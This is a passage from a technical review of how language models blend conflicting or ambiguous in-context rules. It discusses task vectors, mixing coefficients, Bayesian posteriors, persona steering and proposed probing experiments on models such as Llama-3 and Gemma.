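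The researchers chose the axes by linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate groups widely relative to the spread within each group. Because the method is designed to produce gaps, the gaps between the single-task groups are weak evidence. If there are fewer vectors than entries in each vector (4,096 here), the method can separate even vectors that were assigned to groups at random.

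The positions of the mixed vectors are more informative, because separating the single tasks doesn't by itself force the vector for a prompt with mostly French demonstrations to lie closer to French than the vector for an even mixture. This assumes that the axes depend only on the single-task vectors. If the method was also separating the mixtures, it could have helped to spread them out.

The mixtures of two tasks are also better evidence than the mixtures of three, because a vector that contained no task might land in the middle of the triangle but would be unlikely to move along an edge as the proportions changed. The plot still can't show how far any mixed vector is from the line.

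### Injecting a mixture

A causal test is to build a blended vector and see what it makes the model do. The researchers averaged the task vectors from 100 single-task prompts, each with 60 demonstrations, to get one vector for each task. They then mixed two of these vectors, $a$ and $b$, into $v_\lambda = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)b$.

They gave Llama-3 8B a query with no demonstrations, replaced the hidden state at its last token with $v_\lambda$, and recorded the probability of each task's answer. For each $\lambda$, they averaged the results over 100 queries. For comparison, they ran the model on real mixed prompts in which a share $\lambda$ of the demonstrations came from the first task.

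The blended vectors gave probability to both answers, which shows that later layers can work with a mixture. However, they produced more irrelevant output than real prompts did, and their probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. With German and Italian, irrelevant outputs together had a large share of the probability, although the two right answers were still usually the two most likely.

We should expect some irrelevant output, because injecting a task vector usually works less well than giving demonstrations, even with only one task. In a real prompt, the later layers can also use the demonstrations directly, for example to determine what kind of output should follow. The fair baseline is the amount of irrelevant output at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

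The curved response is also compatible with blending. A model gives each possible token a score and then turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose the gap between the scores of two answers rises steadily from −4 to 4 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The probability of the first answer, ignoring all others, is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(2\lambda-1)}}$$

At a mixing coefficient of $\lambda = 0.75$, this gives 88%. Getting 75% would take a $\lambda$ of about 0.64. So if a real prompt with three quarters of its demonstrations from one task gives 75%, its vector's $\lambda$ may well differ from 0.75.

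The researchers conclude that mixtures of task vectors are enough to produce superposition but don't fully explain it. Their test also used a vector they built themselves, so it doesn't show what the vector from a real mixed prompt does. Yan and colleagues found stronger evidence for blending in their small models, whose predictions changed to match an injected mixture.

### When the first token settles the task

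Superposition rarely lasts past the first token of an answer. After that token, the model tends to continue with a single task, which the researchers call generation collapse. They consider it an obstacle to using superposition in practice and suggest decoding methods that follow several possible outputs at once.

We would expect collapse within a single answer from any model that writes coherently. After "cent", the only one of the four answers that makes sense is "cent soixante-quatorze", even if the model produced "cent" by chance. Collapse therefore doesn't show that the model had chosen French before it began to write.

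A model that answers one query in French may still answer the next in Spanish. Suppose the prompt contains 20 demonstrations in French and 20 in Spanish, and we add the model's French answer to it. A model that chooses each language in proportion to its share of the examples would then use French for the next query with a probability of 21/41, or about 51%. It would keep switching languages between queries while finishing each answer in the language it started with.

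The position at which a task vector is read therefore matters. The hidden state at the last token before the answer can still contain both tasks, but one token later it also reflects the token the model happened to produce.

### Do later studies find the same?

No later study has repeated the whole experiment, but two have tested parts of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used prompts that mix two simple tasks with their combination. A star before two words means replacing each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand". A hash after them means swapping them, so "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad". The query has both symbols, so "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor".

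The models often did only one of the two tasks. As Liu and colleagues added demonstrations of opposites, more answers only gave opposites, and fewer only swapped or did both. They suggest that the model matches the query to demonstrations of one task, with a probability proportional to the number of demonstrations of that task.

This agrees with the finding that proportions matter, but it is weaker evidence for superposition. Liu and colleagues counted answers over many prompts, so a model that performed only one task per prompt could produce the same totals. The symbols also mark which task each demonstration belongs to, so the demonstrations don't really contradict one another.

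*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* tests four Qwen3 and Llama-3 models on demonstrations that contradict each other. One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across the study's two tasks, and accuracy still fell when the other seven of the eight demonstrations were valid. In the arithmetic task, when the corrupted demonstration changed a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed that demonstration's operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

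The researchers also changed the prompt to ask for the operation itself and read the model's predictions with the logit lens. In the last layer they report, the right operation had a probability of 39% and the wrong one 22%. Without the bad demonstration, these were 53% and 0%. The model had therefore kept both rules, but it gave the wrong one much more weight than its share of the demonstrations.

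Attention may be part of the reason. Some heads in the early and middle layers attend heavily to particular positions, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is wrong. Disabling eight of these heads in Llama-3.2-3B improved its performance on corrupted prompts by about 11%, whereas disabling random heads lowered it slightly. A blend's proportions can therefore depend on where each kind of demonstration appears as well as how many there are.

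### Conflicting evidence is different from uncertainty

If a conflicting prompt and a wholly ambiguous one both give a mixing coefficient of 0.5, the two vectors could still mean different things. A learner that sees 20 demonstrations of copying and 20 of the past tense can be quite sure that the prompt contains both rules in equal shares, while one that sees "put → put, spread → spread, cut → cut" may be sure that there is only one rule but have no idea which.

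Two idealized learners make the difference concrete. One assumes that a single rule governs the whole prompt and that each demonstration has a 5% chance of being an error. The other assumes that each line of the prompt draws its own rule, with unknown proportions. If every proportion is equally likely beforehand, and the prompt contains $n_T$ decisive demonstrations of the past tense and $n_C$ of copying, the second learner expects the next line to follow the past tense with probability

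$$\frac{n_T + 1}{n_T + n_C + 2}$$

The table shows the probability that each learner gives to the past tense for the next query, if neither favours a rule at the start:

| Demonstrations | Expects one rule | Expects a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 past tense, 20 copying | 50% | 50% |
| 21 past tense, 20 copying | 95% | 51% |
| 15 past tense, 5 copying | over 99.99% | 73% |
| 3 ambiguous | 50% | 50% |
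| 3 ambiguous, 1 past tense | 95% | 67% |

Uneven mixtures of demonstrations can distinguish a learner that expects one rule from one that expects a mixture, whereas both give 50% on an even mixture. With uneven mixtures, the models look more like the learner that expects a mixture. In the experiments with Llama-3 8B, the output changed gradually with the proportions of the demonstrations. A learner that expected one rule would have switched almost completely as soon as one task had a small majority, and it would have ignored one bad demonstration among seven good ones.

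So the blended vectors in these experiments may accurately describe a mixed prompt without representing any doubt about which rule is right. We can't infer from them whether a model also blends two rules when every demonstration fits both.

A proof in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* shows how a network could process the two kinds of prompt differently internally while giving the same output. The proof constructs a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, that can perform superposition. For each demonstration, the transformer computes the output each known task would have produced and records 1 for that task if it matches the actual output and 0 otherwise. It averages each task's records over the demonstrations and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the query. The proof shows only that such a network can exist, and trained models may work differently.

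The researchers don't apply their construction to ambiguous demonstrations, though this is easy to do. If we list the average for copying first and the past tense second, an evenly conflicting prompt gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. A wholly ambiguous prompt gives $(1, 1)$, because every demonstration matches both tasks. The two tasks have equal weight in each case, so the output could be divided equally between them after either prompt.

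If we treat these averages as task vectors, the references are $(1, 0)$ for copying and $(0, 1)$ for the past tense. Both prompts have a mixing coefficient of 0.5, but $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies on the line between the references, while $(1, 1)$ is about 0.71 from it, half the distance between the references. In a network like this, we could distinguish conflict from ambiguity by the distance from the line, but not by the coefficient.

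Researchers could also add one decisive demonstration and measure how far the coefficient moves. If the model is uncertain which single rule applies, "jump → jumped" should move the coefficient most of the way to the past tense. If the vector reflects the proportions of a mixture, a 41st demonstration should hardly move it.

The closest existing evidence on ambiguous demonstrations comes from Yang and colleagues' work on heads that describe a task in words. One of their prompts reads "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, so the answer should be "Dodge", but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country.

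Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing ambiguous demonstrations with prompts that had the same queries and the same number of demonstrations, but no ambiguous ones. The ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for naming producers, and less strongly, but activated the heads for naming countries more strongly. This suggests that a demonstration that fits two rules can strengthen the unintended one without contradicting the intended one. But the comparison averages over many queries, so it can't show whether the heads for both tasks were active in the same prompt or in different prompts.

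## Do the proportions in the vector behave like probabilities?

A mixing coefficient of 0.8 describes where a vector lies between two references. If it were also the probability that the model assigns to copying, researchers could compare it with the posterior over rules and check whether the model weighs evidence correctly. Yan and colleagues argue that the two match in small models trained from scratch, and they found similar patterns in large ones.

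### The claim, step by step

Yan and colleagues assume that each training sequence comes from one of $K$ hidden sources, each with its own statistics. The source plays the part of the rule. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after $t$ symbols and $\mu_t$ for its average over all sources. The task vector of source $k$ is a limit:

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \text{source } k] - \mu_t \big)$$

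To estimate it, one averages the hidden states over many sequences from source $k$, subtracts the overall average, and finds the value the difference approaches as the sequences get longer. The definition uses long sequences because they leave little doubt about the source.

Earlier in a sequence, several sources may still be plausible. Yan and colleagues propose that the hidden state is then a sum of three parts:

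$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

The first part is the overall average. The second is a weighted sum of the task vectors, with weights $\beta_{t,k}$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The third, $\nu_{s_t}$, depends only on the latest symbol, $s_t$. With two sources, $\beta$ is the mixing coefficient, so up to this point the equation only describes where the hidden state lies. The claim about probability is a further step:

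$$\beta_{t,k} \approx P(\text{source } k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The weights might not behave like probabilities even if the sum fits perfectly. For example, they could move in the right direction but too slowly, or jump straight from 0 to 1.

If the claim is true, the rest of the model only needs to look up what each source predicts for the next symbol and average those predictions using the weights. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers are enough for this, although the proof doesn't show that training would produce such layers.

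### One update, three kinds of learner

Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 for copying over the past tense, a weight of 0.80 on copying. It then sees "put → put", "spread → spread" and "cut → cut". Both rules fit all three, so if the choice of verbs isn't itself evidence, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The next demonstration is "jump → jumped", which we'll say favours the past tense by 20 to 1. The odds become

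$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and the weight on copying falls from 0.80 to $1/(1+5)$, or about 0.17.

Other learners would respond differently to the same prompt:

| Learner | Weight on copying after three ambiguous demonstrations | After "jump → jumped" as well |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a posterior over two exclusive rules | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Expects the prompt to mix the rules | 0.80 | 0.67 |
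| Commits early | 1 after some prompts, 0 after others | The same as before, or a jump from 1 to 0 |

The second learner treats "jump → jumped" as one more line in a mixed list. If it starts as though it had already seen four lines of copying and one of the past tense, its weight on copying falls only from 4/5 to 4/6.

A model that commits early to one rule could still have an average weight of 0.80 on copying, if it settled on copying for four prompts in five. More ambiguous demonstrations wouldn't change its weight on any prompt. On the prompts where it had settled on copying, adding "jump → jumped" would drop the weight from 1 to 0 in one step if the model could still switch rules. Otherwise the weight would stay at 1, and the model would answer "walk" with "walk".

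### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Yan and colleagues trained separate models on three kinds of sequence. In the first, each source is a loaded six-sided die, and the model sees a series of rolls. In the second, each source is a set of six numerical weights, and the model sees inputs paired with noisy outputs, as in linear regression. In the third, each source is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each of six symbols coming next, given the current symbol. The main tests used three sources of each kind.

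Because the researchers had chosen the sources, they could calculate the exact posterior. For the dice, with equal priors, it is

$$P(\text{die } k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = \frac{\prod_{a} p_{k,a}^{\,n_a}}{\sum_{k'} \prod_{a} p_{k',a}^{\,n_a}}$$

where $p_{k,a}$ is the probability that die $k$ shows face $a$, and $n_a$ counts how often that face has come up. If one die shows a six half of the time and another a tenth of the time, each six multiplies the odds by five. A face that is equally likely on both dice leaves the odds alone, just as "put → put" does for copying and the past tense. These sequences therefore contain ambiguous evidence as well as decisive evidence.

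Yan and colleagues estimated each task vector from 1,024 sequences and then found the weights that best fit each hidden state. At the end of a sequence, the source and the latest symbol together accounted for over 91% of the variation in the hidden states in every layer they report. At earlier positions, mixtures of task vectors fit well in most layers, and the weights followed the exact posterior as evidence accumulated.

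The most detailed comparison uses the fourth of six layers in the Markov-chain model. The largest weight and the largest posterior probability always belonged to the same source, and a regression on the weights accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior. Because a regression can stretch or shift the weights to fit, the comparison also included the Hellinger distance between the weights and the posterior, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1. That distance was 0.11. With random vectors in place of the task vectors, the regression accounted for 16% of the variation and the distance was 0.61.

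The match could also be an artefact of forcing the weights to be non-negative, so Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison without that constraint. The weights still followed the posterior closely.

The sum fits the last two layers of the Markov-chain model less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 and 0.52. In those layers, the hidden state mostly contains the model's prediction of the next symbol, which depends jointly on the source and the latest symbol. Information about the source was most clearly a separate component in the third and fourth layers.

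Once a sequence is long, the posterior is close to 0 or 1, and a model that simply picked one source would match it too. Intermediate weights are the real test. They come from the intervention described earlier, in which Yan and colleagues insert a chosen mixture and check whether the predictions match it. The results for all three kinds of sequence were:

| Source | Measure of error | Before | After |
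|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

In all three cases, the predictions moved most of the way to the chosen mixture. For Markov chains, predicting from only the largest source in the mixture would give an average divergence of 0.09, not much worse than the model's 0.06. The averages are close because picking the largest source is nearly right when it dominates the mixture. For even mixtures, picking one source gave large errors, while the model's error stayed low. The later layers can therefore use the proportions of a mixture, not just its largest source.

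### How an average can carry a posterior

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found independent support in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with ten symbols. They also worked out how the vector forms. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, and attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

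$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The rest of the second layer combines this average with the latest symbol to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from one chain but inserted the average from another chain's sequence, its predictions followed the second chain.

When the researchers decoded the average with linear probes, they found that it represented the posterior over chains, not the pair frequencies themselves. This probably can't be exact, because log odds grow with every observation, whereas an average doesn't depend on how many observations went into it. Unless the vectors also carry information about position, ten pairs and a thousand pairs could have the same average even though they justify very different degrees of certainty.

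### Sources the model hasn't memorized

The weights cover only sources that have a task vector. To see what happens with other sources, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training data from three main sources and the rest from up to 1,024 minor ones. They then tested the models on sources that were not in the training data.

With few minor sources, the models treated a new sequence as if it came from one of the sources they knew. With many, they learned to predict new sources from running statistics, such as how often each face of the die had come up. The hidden states for new sources then lay nearly perpendicular to the space of the task vectors. Random directions in a space with 128 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone means little. The researchers therefore removed each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

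| Source | Task-vector directions removed: main sources | Task-vector directions removed: new sources | Other directions removed: main sources | Other directions removed: new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without context. Each set of directions was necessary for one kind of source and almost irrelevant to the other. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of only 2–3% on the main sources.

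The number of sources mattered because it determined how much data each one received. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per minor source constant, the Markov-chain model still retrieved memorized sources with up to 256 minor ones. Gibson and colleagues similarly found that networks with fewer than about 94 chains memorized them and built the averaged vector. Networks with more chains first developed a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which doesn't need a task vector.

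The fitted weights add up to 1 even when the model is using a rule that is not among the references. As with two references, only the distance between the vector and its best-fitting mixture can indicate this.

The sum also depends on the evidence having a compact summary. Yan and colleagues tested this with a language of balanced brackets. Each source was a string of 20 brackets (like a longer "(()())") scattered among random digits. Predicting the next bracket can require knowing which earlier ones are still open, and these may be arbitrarily far back. At some positions, the source and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. Even the number of open brackets left 58–84% unexplained, compared with about 3% for the complete series of brackets so far. The model was storing the history, so its hidden state never settled into a fixed vector for each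 source. The original account still worked for chains whose next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier symbols, up to ten.

### Word tasks in twelve models

In a large language model, nobody knows the full list of rules or their prior probabilities, so the weights can't be compared with an exact posterior. Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern instead. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as translating English into French, giving antonyms and forming the past tense. They read the hidden state at the colon after an input word, at the layer where the task vectors fit best, which was 41–71% of the way through the model.

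With five candidate tasks, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. After one demonstration, picking the task with the largest weight was right 18–32% of the time, depending on the model. After four, it was right at least 97% of the time. After 20, it was always right, and the correct task had an average weight of 0.94–0.96.

The weights look like a posterior at the end of this process but not at the beginning. A pair like "dog: chien" should be enough for an ideal learner to choose French from these five tasks. The weights may have lagged behind the evidence, or the models may have needed a few examples to recognize the format. The hidden states after one demonstration may also have differed, for reasons unrelated to the task, from the reference vectors, which came from prompts with 20 demonstrations.

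Yan and colleagues also tried unnatural tasks, such as writing a word twice or spelling an answer backwards. On these tasks the weights stayed spread out, with the largest averaging 0.37–0.51. That spread could be mistaken for doubt between familiar tasks, but Qwen2.5-7B predicted the right next token on 33–73% of the unnatural prompts that the researchers examined in detail. (The 73% was for doubling, where "run" should become "runrun". The first token may just be "run", which copying would also give.) In most models, the problem could be detected from a poor fit, because the hidden states lay far from the space of the familiar task vectors. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where the fit was 0.41 for unnatural tasks and 0.38 even for ordinary prose, so most of that fit must come from something unrelated to the tasks.

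### Personas: a probability or a share?

For a more gradual build-up of evidence, Yan and colleagues used personas. A prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed statements that one kind of person would make, such as "I don't really care what others think about me", and ended with "Another statement about myself:". There were three personas: psychopathic, interested in science, and agreeable. The researchers built each reference vector from three lists of 128 statements and tested the model on different statements. These are the results for lists of psychopathic statements:

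| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the psychopathic persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Fit ($R^2$) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The first weight is 1/3 by construction, because with no statements all three prompts are identical. The weight then rises steadily to 0.95, but the fit is poor for most of the rise. After 16 statements, the three personas account for only 16% of the variation in the hidden states, so the weight of 0.60 describes a small part of what the vector contains.

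The weight also rises much more slowly than a posterior should. After one statement, the psychopathic persona has a weight of 0.40 and the other two average 0.30, so the odds are 4 to 3 in its favour over each of them. If each further statement gave as much evidence as the first, the odds after 16 statements would be $(4/3)^{16}$, or about 100 to 1, and the weight would be 0.98 instead of the observed 0.60.

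The difference is clearer with mixed lists. Yan and colleagues gave the model 32 statements, some psychopathic and some about science, and varied the proportions. The weight on the psychopathic persona rose almost linearly with its share of the statements, whereas a posterior over exclusive personas should follow a steep S-shaped curve. With 24 psychopathic statements and eight about science, the surplus of 16 would give odds of about 100 to 1 by the same arithmetic, or a weight of 0.99. A straight line puts the weight three quarters of the way from its value for the all-science list to its value for the all-psychopathic list.

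The researchers report a correlation of 0.985 between the weight and the share. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a learner that switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at an even split would still give a correlation of 0.96 at the seven proportions they tested. Their plot does rule out an abrupt switch, because its line is nearly straight.

These weights therefore behave more like proportions than like probabilities of exclusive hypotheses. That would fit a learner that expects a mixture, as does Llama-3 8B's gradual response to conflicting demonstrations. It would also follow if the model just adds up each statement's contribution, as Wang and colleagues found for demonstrations and function vectors. In either case, a weight of 0.75 wouldn't mean that the model assigns a 75% probability to the psychopathic persona being the only right one.

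Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational because they only measured the weights in those models. In the small models, they changed the weights to see how the answers would respond.

### Evidence adds up in log odds

The persona tests build on work that did measure answers under intervention. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit a persona. The researchers also steered the model by injecting a vector, the difference between average hidden states with and without the persona's answers. They varied the strength of the vector, $m$, and the number of examples, $N$, and modelled the odds that the answer would fit the persona:

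$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior, $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and $a$ sets the effect of steering. An ideal learner with equally informative examples would have $\alpha = 0$, so each example would add the same amount to the log odds. When $\alpha$ is positive, the total grows more slowly.

Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the log odds are $-4 + \sqrt{N}$, so the model needs 16 examples before it is equally likely to give either answer. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces this to 9. With $\alpha = 0$ and no steering, the model would need only 4. The probability stays low at first, then rises quickly around the crossover point, so a small change in steering or in the number of examples can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

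For each of five personas, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average answers and then predicted its answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Any S-shaped curve would do fairly well on data that rise from near 0 to near 1, so the crossover points are a stricter test, and for those the correlation was 0.97. The formula also worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and on a task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences were switched around. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that Llama already favoured.

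Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. The data would fit equally well if steering acted as a fixed amount of extra evidence, since priors and evidence add in log odds. Under either interpretation, a vector that doubles the odds for copying in the copying example would change them from 4:1 to 8:1 after the ambiguous demonstrations, and from 1:5 to 2:5 after the decisive one.

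The regularity has limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in one model, Phi-4-mini. The equation also fits averages better than individual responses, so answers to single prompts could switch abruptly even where the average curve is smooth.

The results of Bigelow et al. and Yan et al. also imply different scales for reading a vector. In the small models, the probability changes in proportion to the vector's position, whereas in the steering experiments the log odds do. The earlier example, where a mixing coefficient of 0.75 gave one answer a probability of 88%, follows the log-odds scale.

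The available data don't settle which scale applies to a large model. When Yan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the yes-or-no questions, the weight on a persona correlated with the log odds of its answers at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. But the weight and the log odds both rise as examples accumulate, so the correlation would be strong on either scale. To turn a mixing coefficient into a probability, researchers would have to calibrate it by checking how often the model follows each rule on diagnostic queries at various values of the coefficient.

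An earlier test suggests that the result may not obey the laws of probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a learner gives heads a 70% chance on the next coin toss, its forecast for the toss after that must also be 70%, averaged over the possible outcomes of the next one. Otherwise, its beliefs would drift in a predictable direction without new evidence. The language models they tested violated this property, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink as it should have with more data. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The later equation has a Bayesian form, but its positive $\alpha$ is itself a departure from the ideal.

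### Following a belief through a text

Lists of examples usually push a model in one direction, but the evidence in a story can reverse. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. They also ran the model on the same text without any question, then trained linear probes on the hidden states from this second run to predict the ratings from the first.

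On 500 new stories, the probes were typically off by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both emotions and genres. For a set of unrelated concepts, the error was 0.11. In one story, the predicted happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again after a rescue. The hidden states therefore contained information about the ratings before anyone had asked for them. Reading a rule before a diagnostic query would likewise require the hidden states to already contain information about the rule.

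However, a rating isn't a probability. A reader can be certain that a story is moderately sad, so a score of 5 need not express doubt. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and these side effects tended to be larger for concepts that lay closer together. Two similar rules, such as the simple past and the past participle, might interfere in the same way.

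A model's hidden states may not follow a straight line between two beliefs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the right average and spread. As the true average went from 300 to 700, its hidden states followed a curve. The researchers also moved the hidden state in a straight line from its position for 300 towards its position for 700. When the average of the model's predictions reached 500, their spread was far too wide.

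Whether that is a failure depends on what the midpoint should represent. If it should represent a distribution centred on 500 with the original standard deviation of 100, the straight line misses it. But a learner that couldn't tell whether the average was 300 or 700 should also predict widely spread numbers, with a standard deviation of about 224. No rule lies between copying and the past tense the way 500 lies between 300 and 700, so a straight line is a more reasonable assumption for them.

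Sarfati and colleagues also abruptly changed the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centred on the new average, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. During that time, the model's hidden states supported a wide range of predictions. A model that had committed to one distribution would have kept predicting numbers near 300 or switched to a narrow range near 700. The uncertainty here, however, came from a change in the evidence, not from evidence that fit two rules all along.

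## Can the vector show the chosen rule before the answers differ?

An early reading of a vector would identify the model's rule before anyone sees it answer the query "walk" with "walk" or "walked". But "before" can mean three different things:

- on a query such as "cut", where both rules give the same answer;
- at an earlier layer than the one where the answer takes shape;
- after fewer demonstrations than the model needs to answer reliably.

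Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, if the model chooses a rule only when the query requires it, a vector might reveal the rule at layer 15 of a run on "walk" but not at any layer of a run on "cut".

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studies whether language models represent actions they don't take, and offers some general cautions. A model may already have settled on its output when a hidden state is recorded, even if it hasn't produced that output yet, and layers are steps in a computation, not moments in time. A probe may also infer its target from traces of the prompt. In Sion's first test, a probe had to identify a path the model hadn't chosen, in pairs of related puzzles. It succeeded on 2% of the pairs, while a baseline using only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

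### When both rules give the same answer

A direct test would compare a vector read from each wholly ambiguous prompt with the model's answer to a diagnostic query after the same demonstrations. No published study appears to have done this with task or function vectors. Bakalova and colleagues used prompts in which every demonstration was ambiguous, but only as a source of activations to put into other prompts.

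The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Yang and colleagues, in their work on heads that describe a task in words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the demonstrations "[2, 5] → 2, [4, 3] → 4", which fit both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". In the control prompts, the second demonstration was "[3, 4] → 4", which fits only the even number. The model chose the even number for 94% of queries after the control demonstrations and for 0% after the ambiguous ones. (A score of 0% is possible only if the queries were diagnostic, with the even number second, as in "[1, 6]".)

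After the ambiguous demonstrations, the even-number heads were less active and the first-number heads were more active, which matches the change in the answers. The words for the first-number task, such as "first" and "beginning", were clear. Those for the even-number task were "pair", "two" and "duo", which might just describe a list of two numbers. Even so, list length can't explain the change, because every list in both kinds of prompt has two numbers.

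This experiment can't show whether the heads predict the choice from prompt to prompt. All the ambiguous prompts had the same two demonstrations, and the model never chose the even number, so its choice didn't vary. Yang and colleagues also measured the heads on the diagnostic queries, not on earlier queries where the rules agree. Most of these heads are not function-vector heads, so a function vector might not show the same change.

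A test of prediction needs a pair of rules between which the model's choice varies. Ye and colleagues provide some candidates. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on prompts with one decisive demonstration, then removed that demonstration to see which rule the model would follow by default:

| First rule | Second rule | Prompts on which the model followed the first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the letter in a fixed position | Pick the letter that differs from the rest | 98% |
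| Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters | 34.5% |
| "True" if the verb is "like" | "True" if the object is a city | 100% |
| "True" if the verb ends in "-ing" | "True" if the sentence starts with "The" | 98% |
| "True" if there is an adjective | "True" if the sentence is in title case | 68.5% |

For three of these pairs, anyone could predict the model's choice at least 98% of the time without looking at a hidden state. The pair with adding and multiplying is more useful because always guessing "multiply" would be right only about 65.5% of the time. Predictions from a vector would have to be more accurate than that. But the queries varied along with the demonstrations, so the queries alone might explain why the model sometimes added and sometimes multiplied.

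There is also evidence that activations can determine which of two rules a model follows when the prompt fits both. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses patterns of three words, in which the last word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). A prompt with no demonstrations and only the first two words fits both rules. On such prompts, Gemma-2 2B gave the ABA answer 1% of the time. When the researcher replaced the outputs of 16 attention heads with those from a prompt with ten ABA demonstrations, this rose to 56%. With outputs from an ABB prompt, the model gave the ABB answer to the same queries 73% of the time, up from 8%. But because the researcher chose the rule by choosing where the activations came from, the experiment doesn't test whether activations reveal a choice that the model makes unaided.

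### The missing experiment

With the methods described so far, a direct test would have five steps:

1. Find two rules between which the model's choice varies, and write several hundred wholly ambiguous prompts with different demonstrations in different orders.
2. Compute the reference vectors and choose the layer using only clear prompts.
3. End every ambiguous prompt with the same query, such as "cut", and compute the mixing coefficient of each prompt's vector and its distance from the line between the references.
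4. Replace "cut" with each of 20 diagnostic queries, such as "walk", and record the probabilities of the two answers.
5. Check whether the coefficients from step 3 predict the probabilities from step 4, prompt by prompt.

The prediction from the vector has to be more accurate than simpler ones. If certain verbs make the model more likely to copy, a program given only the text could learn this, and a prediction from a vector that contains traces of those verbs could succeed for the same reason.

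Sion proves a simple result that helps here. Suppose two inputs look identical to a predictor but have opposite right answers. The predictor must treat them alike, so it can be right about only one of them. Researchers could look for pairs of prompts that have the same demonstrations in different orders and lead the model to follow different rules. A predictor that knows which verbs are in the prompt, but not their order, can't exceed 50% on such pairs. If the vector does better, it contains more than the list of verbs. (In Sion's own paired test, on unchosen paths, a probe of the hidden states scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better than chance.)

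The vector might still contain only the order of the verbs, which a program could also read from the text. To find out whether the model uses the coefficient to choose a rule, researchers would have to change the coefficient in runs on "walk" and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers should also measure how consistent the model is across the 20 diagnostic queries. If it copies the word in ten of them and gives the past tense in the other ten, no single reading from "cut" could predict every answer. They could estimate the best achievable accuracy by using the answers to half of the queries to predict the answers to the rest.

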